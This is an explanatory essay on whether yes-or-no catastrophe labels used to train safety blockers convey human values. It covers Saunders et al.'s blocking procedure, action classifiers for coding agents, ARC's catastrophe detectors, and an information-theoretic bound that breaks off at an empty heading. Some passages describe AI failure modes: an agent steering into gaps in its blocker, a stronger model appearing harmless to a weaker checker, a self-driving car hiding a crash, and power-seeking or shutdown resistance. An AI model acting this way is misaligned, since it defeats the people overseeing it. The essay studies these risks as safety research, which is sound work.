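# How much of human values binary catastrophe labels transfer

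## What catastrophe labels are and what it means for them to carry values

A catastrophe label is a person's yes-or-no judgment about whether an action or outcome is unacceptable even once. Machine learning researchers began using these labels to keep a system safe while it is still learning. A human overseer watches what the system is about to do and blocks the worst actions. A second program then learns from those decisions to block such actions in the overseer's place.

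Each label is only a yes or a no, but the person who assigns it usually has in mind that people can be hurt, that a child on the pavement might run out, and that arriving late matters much less than either. Whether the machine learns any of this is a separate question from whether it avoids catastrophes.

### A car that is learning to drive

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) illustrates the problem with a car that may drive slowly while it learns but must never hit a pedestrian, even on its first day.

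The program that makes the car's decisions is the *agent*. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as the car's speed, the shape of the road and the people nearby, and an *action* is what the agent does next, such as braking or turning left. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing, so the choice of rewards sets the agent's goal. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward over time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives these standard definitions. It also uses "value function" for the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards, a sense of "value" unrelated to human values.

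A *classifier*, by contrast, is a program that sorts inputs into categories (pedestrian or lamp post, spam or not spam). It learns to do so from examples that someone has already sorted, a method called *supervised learning*.

### Why trial and error cannot teach "never"

If the car learns about pedestrians through the reward alone, even an enormous penalty for hitting one can't prevent the first collision, because the penalty arrives afterward. Making the penalty larger only changes how sharply the agent reacts to that collision. An agent that starts with no prior knowledge and builds no model of its surroundings will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders expects that such a car would have to run people over many times before it learned to avoid them.

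The lesson may not last either. Once the car drives well, it accumulates many hours of experience in which nobody gets hurt. That experience gradually overwrites what it learned from the collisions, until it hits somebody again and relearns. Saunders calls this the "Sisyphean curse". He and his colleagues saw it happen in a video game, where an agent trained with penalties alone never completely stopped doing what it was penalized for.

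Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with proven guarantees work by trying essentially every behaviour, which is sensible only if no single mistake is too harmful. These algorithms are usually judged by regret, the gap between the agent's total reward and what a good reference policy would have received, and the usual aim is for average regret to shrink towards zero. A self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in its first week could still meet that aim if it drove well for long enough afterwards.

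*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that has tried neither cannot tell which is which. Refusing to try anything new doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may then miss Heaven.

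They group the solutions into three kinds. Researchers can assume that every error is recoverable, give the agent enough knowledge in advance, or let it ask for help. Not every error on a real road is recoverable. Every error would be recoverable in a simulator, but Saunders and colleagues thought in 2017 that simulating people accurately was infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Advance knowledge can come from hand-written rules, but these do not cover the variety of real accidents. Training the agent to copy a careful human driver gives it a much safer start, but any gap between the copy and the driver can be dangerous, and later training on reward can bring the bad behaviour back.

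That leaves outside help, which in practice has mostly meant a person. An exception is *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025), which studies an agent that has no mentor and may abstain from acting when its inputs look too unfamiliar. This can work where abstaining is safe, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway may have no safe way to abstain. An agent that only holds back from the unfamiliar also learns nothing about which outcomes people mind, because that requires someone to judge them.

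### The blocking procedure

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) described an early version. An agent moves around a grid with lava pits. When it tries to step into lava, a human blocks the move and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent observes only the large penalty and its unchanged position, with no sign that a person intervened.

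Saunders and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the lava grid, added the step that matters most here, which was to train a classifier on the human's recorded decisions. For the car, the procedure works as follows.

1. In some state *s*, the agent proposes an action *a*. Say it proposes to hold its speed while a man steps off the kerb ahead.
2. The overseer looks at *s* and *a* before anything happens. If the action is tolerable, it goes through, however clumsy it may be. If it is catastrophic, the overseer substitutes a safe action *a\** (here, braking), and the agent receives a penalty in place of its ordinary reward.
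3. The system stores the pair (*s*, *a*) with a binary label for whether the overseer blocked it.
4. Engineers train a classifier, the *blocker*, to predict the label from the pair. They keep some of the labelled cases out of the training and test the blocker on those.
5. When the blocker does well on the held-back cases, the overseer retires and the blocker takes over.

The overseer has to stop watching at some point, because nobody can watch an agent for the 100 million time steps its training may take. The blocker stays in place permanently, even after the agent drives well, which guards against the forgetting described above.

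The blocker produces a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no, and the engineers choose a threshold above which it blocks. A low threshold leads to *false positives*, where the blocker stops something harmless, as when the car brakes for a letterbox. If the threshold is high, the blocker lets through some real catastrophes, which are called *false negatives*. Saunders and colleagues cared far more about false negatives, so they advise starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent is free enough to learn its task.

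The procedure involves two learners. The blocker learns from the labels, while the agent never sees them and learns from penalties to stop proposing whatever brings the penalties on. Engineers can also take a blocker trained alongside one agent and set it to guard another. So if the labels carry any of the overseer's values, the blocker is the first place to look for them. The blocker has little else to learn from in the stored data. The record can include the substitute action as well as the label, but in one of the games that Saunders and colleagues used, the substitute was always the same move.

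The overseer must also be quick enough, and the harm must still be avoidable when the verdict comes. If the car is already sliding on ice towards somebody, blocking the accelerator does not help, because the mistake came several seconds earlier. Saunders and colleagues restricted their experiments to "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a correction at the last moment can prevent.

Models similar to the blocker now check the actions of AI systems that use computers. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a model that reviews each action an agent proposes and chooses whether to execute it, refuse it or, in doubtful cases, ask the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews a coding agent's actions instead of having the user approve them. The classifier is meant to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside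 the user's environment.

Anthropic's reasons for the change also bear on whether values can be learned from approvals. Users approved 97% of prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more prompts. An approval may therefore record no judgement at all, and a blocker trained on such approvals would learn to allow dangerous commands that tired people had let through.

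### What counts as a catastrophe

Saunders and colleagues define catastrophic actions as those the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. They deliberately do not formalize the concept and let the overseer specify it case by case. On this definition, the overseer can be inattentive or inconsistent but cannot really be wrong about what is catastrophic.

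The other working definition of a catastrophe is an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. Under this definition the overseer can be wrong, because an action may look harmless to everyone who reviews it and still cause the event. A catastrophe can also occur when the car did nothing that an overseer should have blocked, for example if somebody falls from a footbridge onto the bonnet.

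For an attentive overseer of an ordinary car, the two definitions nearly always agree. They differ when a person can't easily foresee an action's consequences. In those cases, a perfect imitation of the overseer's blocking would also repeat the overseer's mistakes.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors and discriminatory sentencing as well as crashes. The fact that the harm can't be repaired helps explain why even one catastrophe is too many, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm. All these definitions distinguish catastrophes from results that are merely poor, such as driving slowly, which the overseer allows.

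### Three things "carrying values" could mean

The weakest claim is that the labels contain *information about what the overseer prefers*. Suppose the overseer has blocked the car fifty times when it was about to hit somebody, but has let it scrape many litter bins. Anyone who reads the record can infer that the overseer minds injuries to people much more than damage to bins. This claim is about the record, so it can be true even if a particular blocker trained on that record learns nothing about these preferences.

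A stronger claim is that the learner reaches *correct verdicts on new cases*, meaning the verdicts the overseer would have given. Engineers train the blocker to do this. The held-back cases in step 4 are only a limited test of it, because they come from the same streets, weeks and stage of the agent's training as the cases the blocker learned from.

The strongest claim is that the learner picks up *the overseer's reasons*, so that its verdicts depend on the same thing as the overseer's. In the car example, that is whether somebody would be hurt. The learner's verdict must change when the danger to a person changes and stay the same when only the scenery changes, but this need not involve any inner understanding.

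Research on language models distinguishes verdicts from reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues warn that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning with nothing stable underneath, which they call the "facsimile problem".

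Most of the available evidence concerns verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, fewer than half asked for any justification, and only a third looked at whether a model could weigh the morally relevant features of a case. A language model can at least write out a justification, though it is unclear how much that is worth. The car's blocker produces only a single number, so the only way to find out what the number depends on is to vary the scene and see how the number changes.

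Suppose that all the car's training took place in a town centre where people cross the road only at painted crossings. The overseer blocked the car whenever it was about to drive into someone, and every one of those people was on a crossing. Two rules now fit the whole record:

- block if the car would hit a person;
- block if the car would drive over an occupied crossing.

The two rules score equally well on held-out cases from the same town, so a blocker that has learned the crossing rule passes its test. It keeps giving the right verdicts in those streets after the overseer retires, but when a woman crosses between junctions, it lets the car drive on.

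Something close to this has happened, though not with a blocker. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian. McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quotes the investigators as saying that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian "unless that object was near a crosswalk".

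The investigators treated this as a limitation of the system's design, and nothing in their account suggests that the system learned it from an overseer's labels. The crash therefore shows that a rule tied to crossings can contribute to a crash, but it isn't evidence of how often blockers learn such rules. The car's overseer, an operator whose job was to intervene, was looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

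In the imaginary town, further cases from the painted crossings would have fit both rules equally well, however many were added, but one labelled case of somebody crossing elsewhere would have been enough to tell the rules apart.

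## Why catastrophe might require less of human values than values as a whole

The number of such cases a learner needs depends on how complex the overseer's concept is. Human values as a whole seem far too complex to teach with yes-or-no labels. The concept of catastrophe might be simpler, and several researchers have planned their work around that hope.

One version of this idea splits the problem of aligning AI into two parts. Daniel Ziegler, who worked on a catastrophe classifier at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, described the split in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, and credited it to the researcher Paul Christiano. The first part, scalable oversight, is giving a system good feedback on work that people find hard to judge. The second, catastrophe minimization, is making sure that the system never does something disastrous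 before feedback can correct it. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* goes further and proposes preventing particularly bad outcomes as an alternative to aligning AI with human values.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. The plan needs a "catastrophe detector", a program that, like the blocker, looks at a proposed action and answers yes or no. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, ARC's researchers say they do not know how to build a good detector. They nevertheless expect estimation to be harder than specifying what a catastrophe is, so they have spent little time on the specification.

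### Errors in one direction

Blocking catastrophes may require less of human values partly because a blocker can be badly wrong about harmless actions and still do its job. A system that pursues human values as hard as it can has no such leeway. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* in response to a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also doubts that labelled examples can convey an intended concept. Carlsmith accepts that a powerful optimizer with slightly wrong long-term values could produce a world nearly worthless to people, but he argues that nobody has to build one. In his view, a safe system needs to follow instructions and reject "rogue" options such as resisting shutdown or taking over. Its motives for rejecting them can be crude, or even alien, if they lead it to reject them on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. He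 notes that people find image classifiers reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make.

Some notation makes the leeway easier to see. Write *K* for the set of catastrophic actions, *B* for the set that the blocker stops, and *U* for some set of actions that would get the job done. The blocker is good enough if

*K* ⊆ *B* and *B* ∩ *U* = ∅,

that is, if it stops every catastrophe and leaves the agent one workable way to do its task. Nothing here requires *B* to equal *K*. On a wide, quiet road, a car can stay three metres away from everybody, and a blocker that enforces the three metres needs no idea of why people matter. ARC relies on the same leeway when it suggests that a weaker, trusted model could check a stronger one's proposals and flag whatever it does not understand.

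The leeway shrinks as useful actions get closer to catastrophic ones. A car that must stay three metres from pedestrians can't drive down a narrow street on market day. The problem is worse for a surgical robot, because every useful cut is a few millimetres from a harmful one, and any generous margin rules out the operation. Engineers then have to trim *B* until it nearly matches *K*, and the exact boundary matters again. Near that boundary, an overseer also has to make trade-offs, such as how much risk to a pedestrian to tolerate when the vehicle is an ambulance. So by this argument, the learner can do without most of human values only in tasks that leave a wide gap between useful and catastrophic actions. ARC states this condition as a requirement that some useful model almost never triggers the detector.

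Stopping must also be safe. Redwood's classifier filtered the output of a text generator, and when it rejected a passage the generator wrote another, so a cautious threshold reduced quality only slightly. A car in the middle lane of a motorway can't safely stop. ARC acknowledges that some high-stakes situations have no safe fallback, and that filtering a model's actions could itself be catastrophic. In those situations a false positive could cause the kind of event the filter is meant to prevent, so blocking more actions isn't always safer.

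Carlsmith raises a further difficulty for his own view, which is that an agent with long-term goals may look for the nearest strategy that its scruples don't rule out. With a blocker, the agent's proposals may drift towards whatever part of *K* the set *B* fails to cover. A margin large enough to handle random mistakes may therefore be too small for an agent that benefits from finding the gaps.

### Whether people agree about the worst outcomes

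If people with different values agree about what is worst, an overseer's labels need not depend much on whose values the overseer holds. Such agreement is plausible because almost any plan for a life requires staying alive and reasonably healthy. *Convergence and compromise* gives the example of pleasure-based and preference-based theories of wellbeing, which agree that good health is normally good for a person although neither values it for its own sake. It also warns that such agreement will probably break down once people have all the health and wealth they can use and turn to what they value in itself. That warning bears more on the best outcomes than on the worst, since people who disagree about the point of a long life can still agree that dying early is bad.

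Several studies have asked people to rate harmful material, mostly text written to or by language models, and their results are mixed. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), raters graded prompts on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". At least two people rated each of 225 prompts, which gave 945 pairs of ratings. Both ratings were "completely harmful" in 23.9% of pairs and "completely safe" in 15.6%, and the researchers concluded that agreement is strongest on clear-cut cases. However, these are shares of all pairs, so they partly reflect how often raters used each grade. When the researchers reduced the grades to a yes or a no, agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had picked borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong.

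Raters in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) disagreed most often over whether a reply was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and hardly ever by the full width of the scale. This too may reflect agreement about the worst replies, but the number of disagreements at each level depends on what the models wrote, because raters can only disagree about severe replies if a model produces some. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), agreement was high overall, at 0.799 on a similar measure, but the levels at which raters disagreed varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 refused often, and over half the disagreements about its replies were between "refusal" and "not at all harmful". For Pixtral 12B, from the French company Mistral, more than 20% of the disagreements were at the severe end.

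*DisaBench* (2026) is more informative because it compares kinds of harm. Four people rated prompts that might lead a model to harm disabled people. They ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. It was among the lowest for "erasure" (roughly, treating disabled people as if they did not exist), although erasure's average harmfulness rating was one of the highest. That average comes from a small sample, and kappa, a measure of agreement, can be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Still, the pattern suggests that agreement depends on how easily people can recognize a harm, such as an injury, rather than on how severe it is.

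The four raters also used the scale differently. One had a median rating of 2 and another had a median of 4. If they had given yes-or-no labels instead, with the cutoff at 3, the first would have rejected fewer than half of the prompts and the second more than half. Their labels would often have clashed even though they agreed about which harms were worse, because a binary label depends on each person's cutoff and doesn't record how they rank the harms.

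The least encouraging result comes from *Farsight* (2024), which studied a tool that helps developers imagine how an AI application might hurt people. Seven raters judged 895 of these harms, with three raters per harm. Their agreement on whether a harm was severe was barely better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.09. Most of the studies also used small groups of raters. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, but which content people considered worst varied significantly between countries.

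None of these studies covered events that people would refuse to accept even once, so they test the hope only indirectly. Based on their results, overseers from very different backgrounds would probably all stop a car heading for a child. For harms to dignity or a group's standing, the labels probably depend a good deal on who supplies them.

### Catastrophes that share a form

A more theoretical argument is that the worst things an AI system could do resemble one another, whatever the system is trying to achieve. Alex Turner (2020), in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, bases this argument on attainable utility. For a goal with reward function *R*, the attainable utility in state *s*, written *V\*ᵣ*(*s*), is the largest total reward an agent could still collect from there. An agent has *power* when its attainable utility is high for many goals. A catastrophe for somebody is an event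 that destroys their ability to get what they want.

Some catastrophes in this sense are catastrophic only under one set of values. For example, an agent that wants a universe in which nobody has ever tied a shoe suffers a catastrophe as soon as anyone ties one. Others, which Turner calls objective, ruin the prospects of agents with many different goals, as an asteroid strike would. He thinks that most human catastrophes are objective. Human values may be complicated and easy to get wrong, but people who still have time, energy, resources and competence can build a good future. Specifying what would keep them in that position takes much less detail than describing the future they would build.

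The conjecture is that if an agent has a goal at odds with ours, the best way to pursue it will tend to be catastrophic for us, because gaining power helps with almost any goal. A system whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make staples would both benefit from having money and computers, and from being impossible to switch off. If so, labels for a few kinds of power-seeking would cover most of the danger, and an overseer would not have to foresee every strange goal an AI system might have.

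Turner allows for exceptions. A malicious agent might harm people as an end in itself, and an AI system that mismanaged a power grid could set off a nuclear war without seeking power. He also leaves aside the risks that arise when many people deploy such systems at once.

Commenting on the post, Joe Collman also compared the conjecture to the statement that people teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen. The statement is true, but giving them oxygen would not save them. Similarly, even if power-seeking is the usual cause of catastrophe, an agent that never sought power could still cause one in another way. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that an agent told to avoid objective catastrophes would still have a reason to remove humans from control, since that is terrible for humans but need not be terrible for other agents. Turner replied that he did not intend "not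 an objective catastrophe" as a target for an agent to optimize. That is a fair answer, but Steiner's point matters for labels because an overseer who wants to protect people in particular has to convey that people's power is what counts.

Philosophers have also questioned how general the tendency to seek power is. David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to mathematical results of this type, including one by Turner and colleagues. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft that applies decision theory to agents with randomly chosen desires, finds that rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and keep more options open later. It does not find the same for the other aims usually listed as useful for most goals, such as acquiring resources. If these critics are right, AI catastrophes may be less likely than Turner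 fears, but those that do happen would be less alike and so harder to cover with a few kinds of label.

### Catastrophes that take skill

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (2022) is optimistic because the worst catastrophes are difficult to cause. Redwood had trained its classifier to catch story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, and it often failed by accident, letting a passage through because it did not understand that the passage involved an injury. Ziegler contrasts this with an AI system that hacks into the data centre where it runs and feeds the operators false data so that everything looks normal, which no system would do through a misunderstanding. A system able to do this should also be able to avoid it, given the right incentives, because it only has to refrain. ARC similarly reasons that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system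 to take by accident.

To study these "competent catastrophes", Ziegler suggested that Redwood change the experiment to count only vividly described injuries, and train the generator itself to avoid them instead of training a classifier to catch them. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, because it could not describe an injury vividly. A generator that could do so would model such descriptions well enough to be trained to avoid them. Ziegler left open whether the experiment would work out this way.

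The argument applies more to the agent than to the blocker, which still fails whenever it does not understand what it is looking at. The argument also leaves out many ordinary disasters that take no skill to cause. For example, a car can run somebody over because its software misclassifies the person as a shadow.

If the right incentives come from labels, the overseer has to recognize a catastrophe in order to label it, and the same skill that helps a system avoid a catastrophe can make the catastrophe hard for the overseer to see. For this reason, *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) proposes that a powerful system should be judged by a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system itself. ARC worries that a weaker checker may have no chance of detecting certain catastrophic actions. If the stronger model knows which actions those are, it can behave well everywhere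 else and appear harmless.

Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful, partly because language models learn human concepts such as harmlessness early in training. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in a system smarter than people. All these arguments also depend on the assumption that people have already decided what counts as a catastrophe.

### A crash and a cover-up

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, challenged that assumption in an online exchange with Turner about limiting an AI system's impact on the world. Turner had suggested, with low confidence, that designers might be able to get any two of three things: large effects, no need for an ontology (a ready-made list of the things in the world, such as people and cars), and few assumptions about human values. An agent that could do a great deal of good and still avoid catastrophe might then need an ontology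 but not much information about what people prefer. Barnett said he would be surprised if that were true.

Barnett's reason was that people do not treat all terrible failures alike. In an example he borrowed from Christiano, someone training a self-driving car might consider a crash tragic but acceptable, and a deliberate attempt to hide the crash unacceptable. Nobody wants either to happen even once, but a car that hides a crash is using its abilities against the people in charge of it, not just failing at its task. Barnett saw no way to separate acceptable failures from unacceptable ones consistently without inferring what people value.

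The size of the damage doesn't determine which case counts as a catastrophe. The crash wrecks a car and perhaps devastates a family, while the cover-up may amount to one deleted file. A blocker that learned to stop large physical changes would get both cases wrong, blocking the crash and allowing the cover-up.

Turner replied that people are too quick to conclude that a problem requires information about values. Even when defining a behaviour seems to require that information, there may be another way to get the behaviour. An AI system that does only small things would avoid many disasters, and building one should not require a full account of everything people dislike. He suggested testing Barnett's reasoning on *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task. Listing all the objectionable ways to do this would also seem to depend on human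 values. In the simplest form of the problem, however, designers can have the agent judge its plans by its present goal, whatever that goal is, and tampering with the signal does nothing to achieve it.

Turner's own alternative is attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for actions that greatly change its ability to pursue a range of other goals. He said in a 2021 interview with AXRP that only a very small set of objectives would lead to a non-catastrophic outcome if a system optimized for them, which gave him a strong reason to look for such a method. It might even handle the cover-up, since an agent that escapes correction keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. Whether it would penalize deleting one file depends on how much the deletion changes what the agent can do.

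Turner's reply seems right about behaviour, since a system can avoid some catastrophes without any account of why they are bad. But it doesn't help anyone who hopes to teach values through labels, because a system that avoids disaster by doing only small things has learned nothing about what people care about. More generally, a simple concept of catastrophe would be good for safety, but the less of human values the concept requires, the less a learner can infer about those values from catastrophe labels.

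Barnett's point still applies wherever a person has to decide what counts as a catastrophe, and researchers who work closely together decide this differently. Christiano's 2016 post uses the example of a self-driving car that speeds up in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. ARC, his own organization, later wrote that a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable but not catastrophic, and gave the destruction of all life on Earth as an example of a catastrophe. Both define a catastrophe in almost the same way, as an event that must never happen, but they disagree about how bad an event has to be to qualify, which the definition doesn't specify.

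Christiano's rules for labelling also require a judgement about responsibility. An overseer should mark an episode as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and faced a situation that people had a right to expect it to handle. The second condition is there because Christiano assumes that some policy never leads to a catastrophe in any environment. A commenter noticed that this can't hold if the overseer looks only at outcomes, because some possible environment will produce the bad outcome no matter how the agent acts. The overseer therefore has to judge the decision as well as the result, and consider what it is reasonable to demand of the agent.

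### Where a catastrophe begins and ends

Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) shows that values enter even the definition of human extinction, which looks like the easiest catastrophe to define without them. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will stop being able to support life, so the definition has to say "premature" extinction. It also has to refer to something like "intelligent, sentient life", because it need not be a disaster if humans evolved into another species just as capable of a good life. Greaves chooses these words to pick out what she thinks makes human survival matter.

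Even then, the definition is too narrow. It leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a nuclear war after which a few survivors never rebuild. To include such cases, Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe by the value that it destroys. In simplified form, an event *C* qualifies if

E[*V*] − E[*V* if *C*] > *α* (E[*V*] − E[*V* if *X*]).

Here E[*V*] is the expected value of the future, *X* is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and *α* is some large fraction. The event counts if it destroys nearly as much expected value as extinction would. Greaves suggests 90% for *α* but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The broader definition covers the dictatorship, but it includes *V*, which stands for everything that matters about the future, so an overseer who applied it would need a view about human values as a whole.

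Human extinction is a disputed benchmark for catastrophe. Greaves notes that extinction is not clearly very bad under some views in population ethics, because they give less weight to people who would otherwise never exist. Views that put far more weight on preventing suffering than on creating happiness may not treat extinction as bad at all. Some philosophers think it would be an improvement because of what humans do to other animals. People who hold these views might still agree that a permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe. So how people rank even the worst outcomes depends on their values.

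A different difficulty with smaller disasters is how to count them. H. Orri Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* starts with a train accident at Kaprun, Austria, that killed 155 people. The country held two days of national mourning, and the regional governor spoke of a catastrophe. Road accidents in Austria kill more people than that in a year, but few would call the year's total a catastrophe.

Stefánsson compares three definitions that treat the case differently. The philosopher Martin Peterson calls an outcome catastrophic if its utility is at or below some threshold *n*. By this definition, the train accident can be catastrophic even though none of the road accidents is. Whether a year of road deaths is catastrophic depends on whether the deaths count as one outcome or many. If the government raised the speed limit and 155 more people died, it would be natural to count the deaths together,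 since one decision caused them.

The decision theorist Ralph Keeney instead compares risks. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, he counts the one that could kill more people at once as more catastrophic. A daily 1-in-155 chance of a train accident that kills 155 people is therefore more catastrophic than one certain road death a day. The legal scholar Richard Posner calls an event a catastrophe only if its harm is so great and sudden that it seems cut off from the events before it, which is true of Kaprun but not of a year of ordinary traffic.

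The blocking procedure leaves out harms that add up over many actions, without anyone having to decide that it should, because the overseer judges one action at a time. Suppose a company's cars all drive slightly too fast past schools. The added danger on any one trip is tiny, so an overseer can reasonably allow it. Over a year, across a large fleet, the extra speed kills a number of children. A blocker could copy every one of the overseer's verdicts and still allow those deaths, because the unacceptable harm comes from all the trips together, and nobody ever showed the overseer that total.

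Some losses have no moment at which a label could apply. Greaves observes that founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, but never founding one would not be, even if most of the future's value depended on it. She also imagines a dictatorship that advanced technology has made permanent, where only the inner circle knows it is permanent and everyone else reasonably hopes for a revolt. The catastrophe happens when the regime takes over, but an overseer who doesn't know what the inner circle knows might see an ordinary bad government.

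How much these cases matter depends partly on how much value the possible futures hold. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines an assumption it calls Dichotomy, that the future will almost certainly be worth either next to nothing or some particular very large amount. If that were true, a yes-or-no label on each possible future would capture most of the difference in value between them. If there are many futures in between, with a third or two thirds of the value lost, the label would put very different losses in the same category.

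Greaves describes a way to simplify a value-laden definition, which she calls "going descriptive". A person replaces the evaluative words with a plain description that they believe picks out the cases that matter most. "Never hit a pedestrian" and "never resist shutdown" are descriptions of this kind, and a learner may well be able to pick them up from labels. Such descriptions cover the simple part of the concept of catastrophe, which is mostly death, injury and the loss of human control. People draw on their values to choose the description, decide how bad is too bad, work out who is responsible and group many small harms into one. A learner that receives just the labels can learn those choices only as far as the labelled cases reveal them.

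## How many bits catastrophe labels can carry

Information theory sets an upper limit on how much yes-or-no labels can reveal about the person who supplied them. The limit depends on the number of labels and the share that mark a catastrophe. Catastrophes are usually rare, so most labels carry very little information.

The unit is the *bit*, which is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A surprising answer carries more than one bit and an expected answer carries less. In general, an answer that had probability *q* carries −log₂ *q* bits. If an overseer marks one case in a hundred as catastrophic, each "catastrophic" carries 6.6 bits and each "acceptable" about 0.01. The average over all the labels, where *p* is the share marked catastrophic, is the *binary entropy*:

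*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A binary catastrophe label can carry at most 1 bit of information on average, which happens when half the labels are "catastrophic". The limit falls to 0.47 bits when one label in ten is "catastrophic", and to 0.08 bits when one in a hundred is.

Given the cases shown, *N* labels can carry at most *N* × *H*(*p*) bits about the overseer's values. The labels can't carry more information about the overseer than they contain in total, and that total is highest when no label helps to predict another. The bound leaves out information in the cases themselves. A single frame of a video game takes thousands of bits to store, but those bits describe the game rather than the overseer's values.

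Real labels carry less information about human values than the maximum of one bit each. Consecutive frames look alike, so the label on one frame usually determines the label on the next, which then adds little information. Some of the labels' entropy also comes from mistakes. If an overseer labeled every case by tossing a coin, the labels would have the maximum entropy of one bit each but contain no information about anyone's values.

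### Four hours of Pong

Saunders and colleagues reported enough about one of their experiments to calculate the maximum number of bits its labels could carry. The agent played Pong, a simple video game version of table tennis, by sliding a paddle up and down one side of the screen. Nothing in ordinary Pong is catastrophic, so the researchers counted moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. They acted as the overseers themselves.

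Their formula for the overseer's time is

*C* = *t*ₕᵤₘₐₙ × *ρ* × *N*_cat,

where *t*ₕᵤₘₐₙ is the average time needed to judge one observation, *ρ* is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and *N*_cat is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs in its training data. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough. That comes to about 19,900 labels and a little over four hours of work.

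The totals in bits given here are calculated from published figures and are not results from the papers. With *p* = 1/166, each Pong label carries at most 0.053 bits on average, and the whole record carries at most about 1,060 bits, about the space needed to store 130 characters of plain text.

After 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to keep away from the bottom, and *ρ* rose to around 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculated that if the agent had been this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 catastrophes would have taken 110 days. The overseer would have given 12 million labels, carrying at most about 2,200 bits. The total is higher because rarer catastrophes each carry more information, but the rate falls from as much as 240 bits an hour to less than one.

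So the safer the agent becomes, the less information each label can carry. This is awkward because the penalties in the blocking procedure are meant to make the agent propose fewer catastrophes. The researchers point out that faster-learning agents can sometimes increase the human labour, because they stop attempting catastrophes before the blocker has seen enough of them.

Some catastrophes are also hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, an agent might need 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge it could fall from. Watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

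Saunders and colleagues suggest using an agent that explores aggressively at first, or one that has practised finding catastrophes in a simulator. They also suggest letting the overseer take a break while the agent is far from danger or in familiar territory. In Pong, if a program could pick out the 120 catastrophes and only 120 safe cases, the overseer could label them all in about three minutes, and each label would carry up to one bit.

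However, those 240 labels can carry at most 240 bits, far fewer than 1,060. The program that picked out the cases would already need to contain rough information about where the danger was, and the overseer would only supply the rest. The program also must not miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is what people require of the blocker too.

### 166,000 labels about injuries

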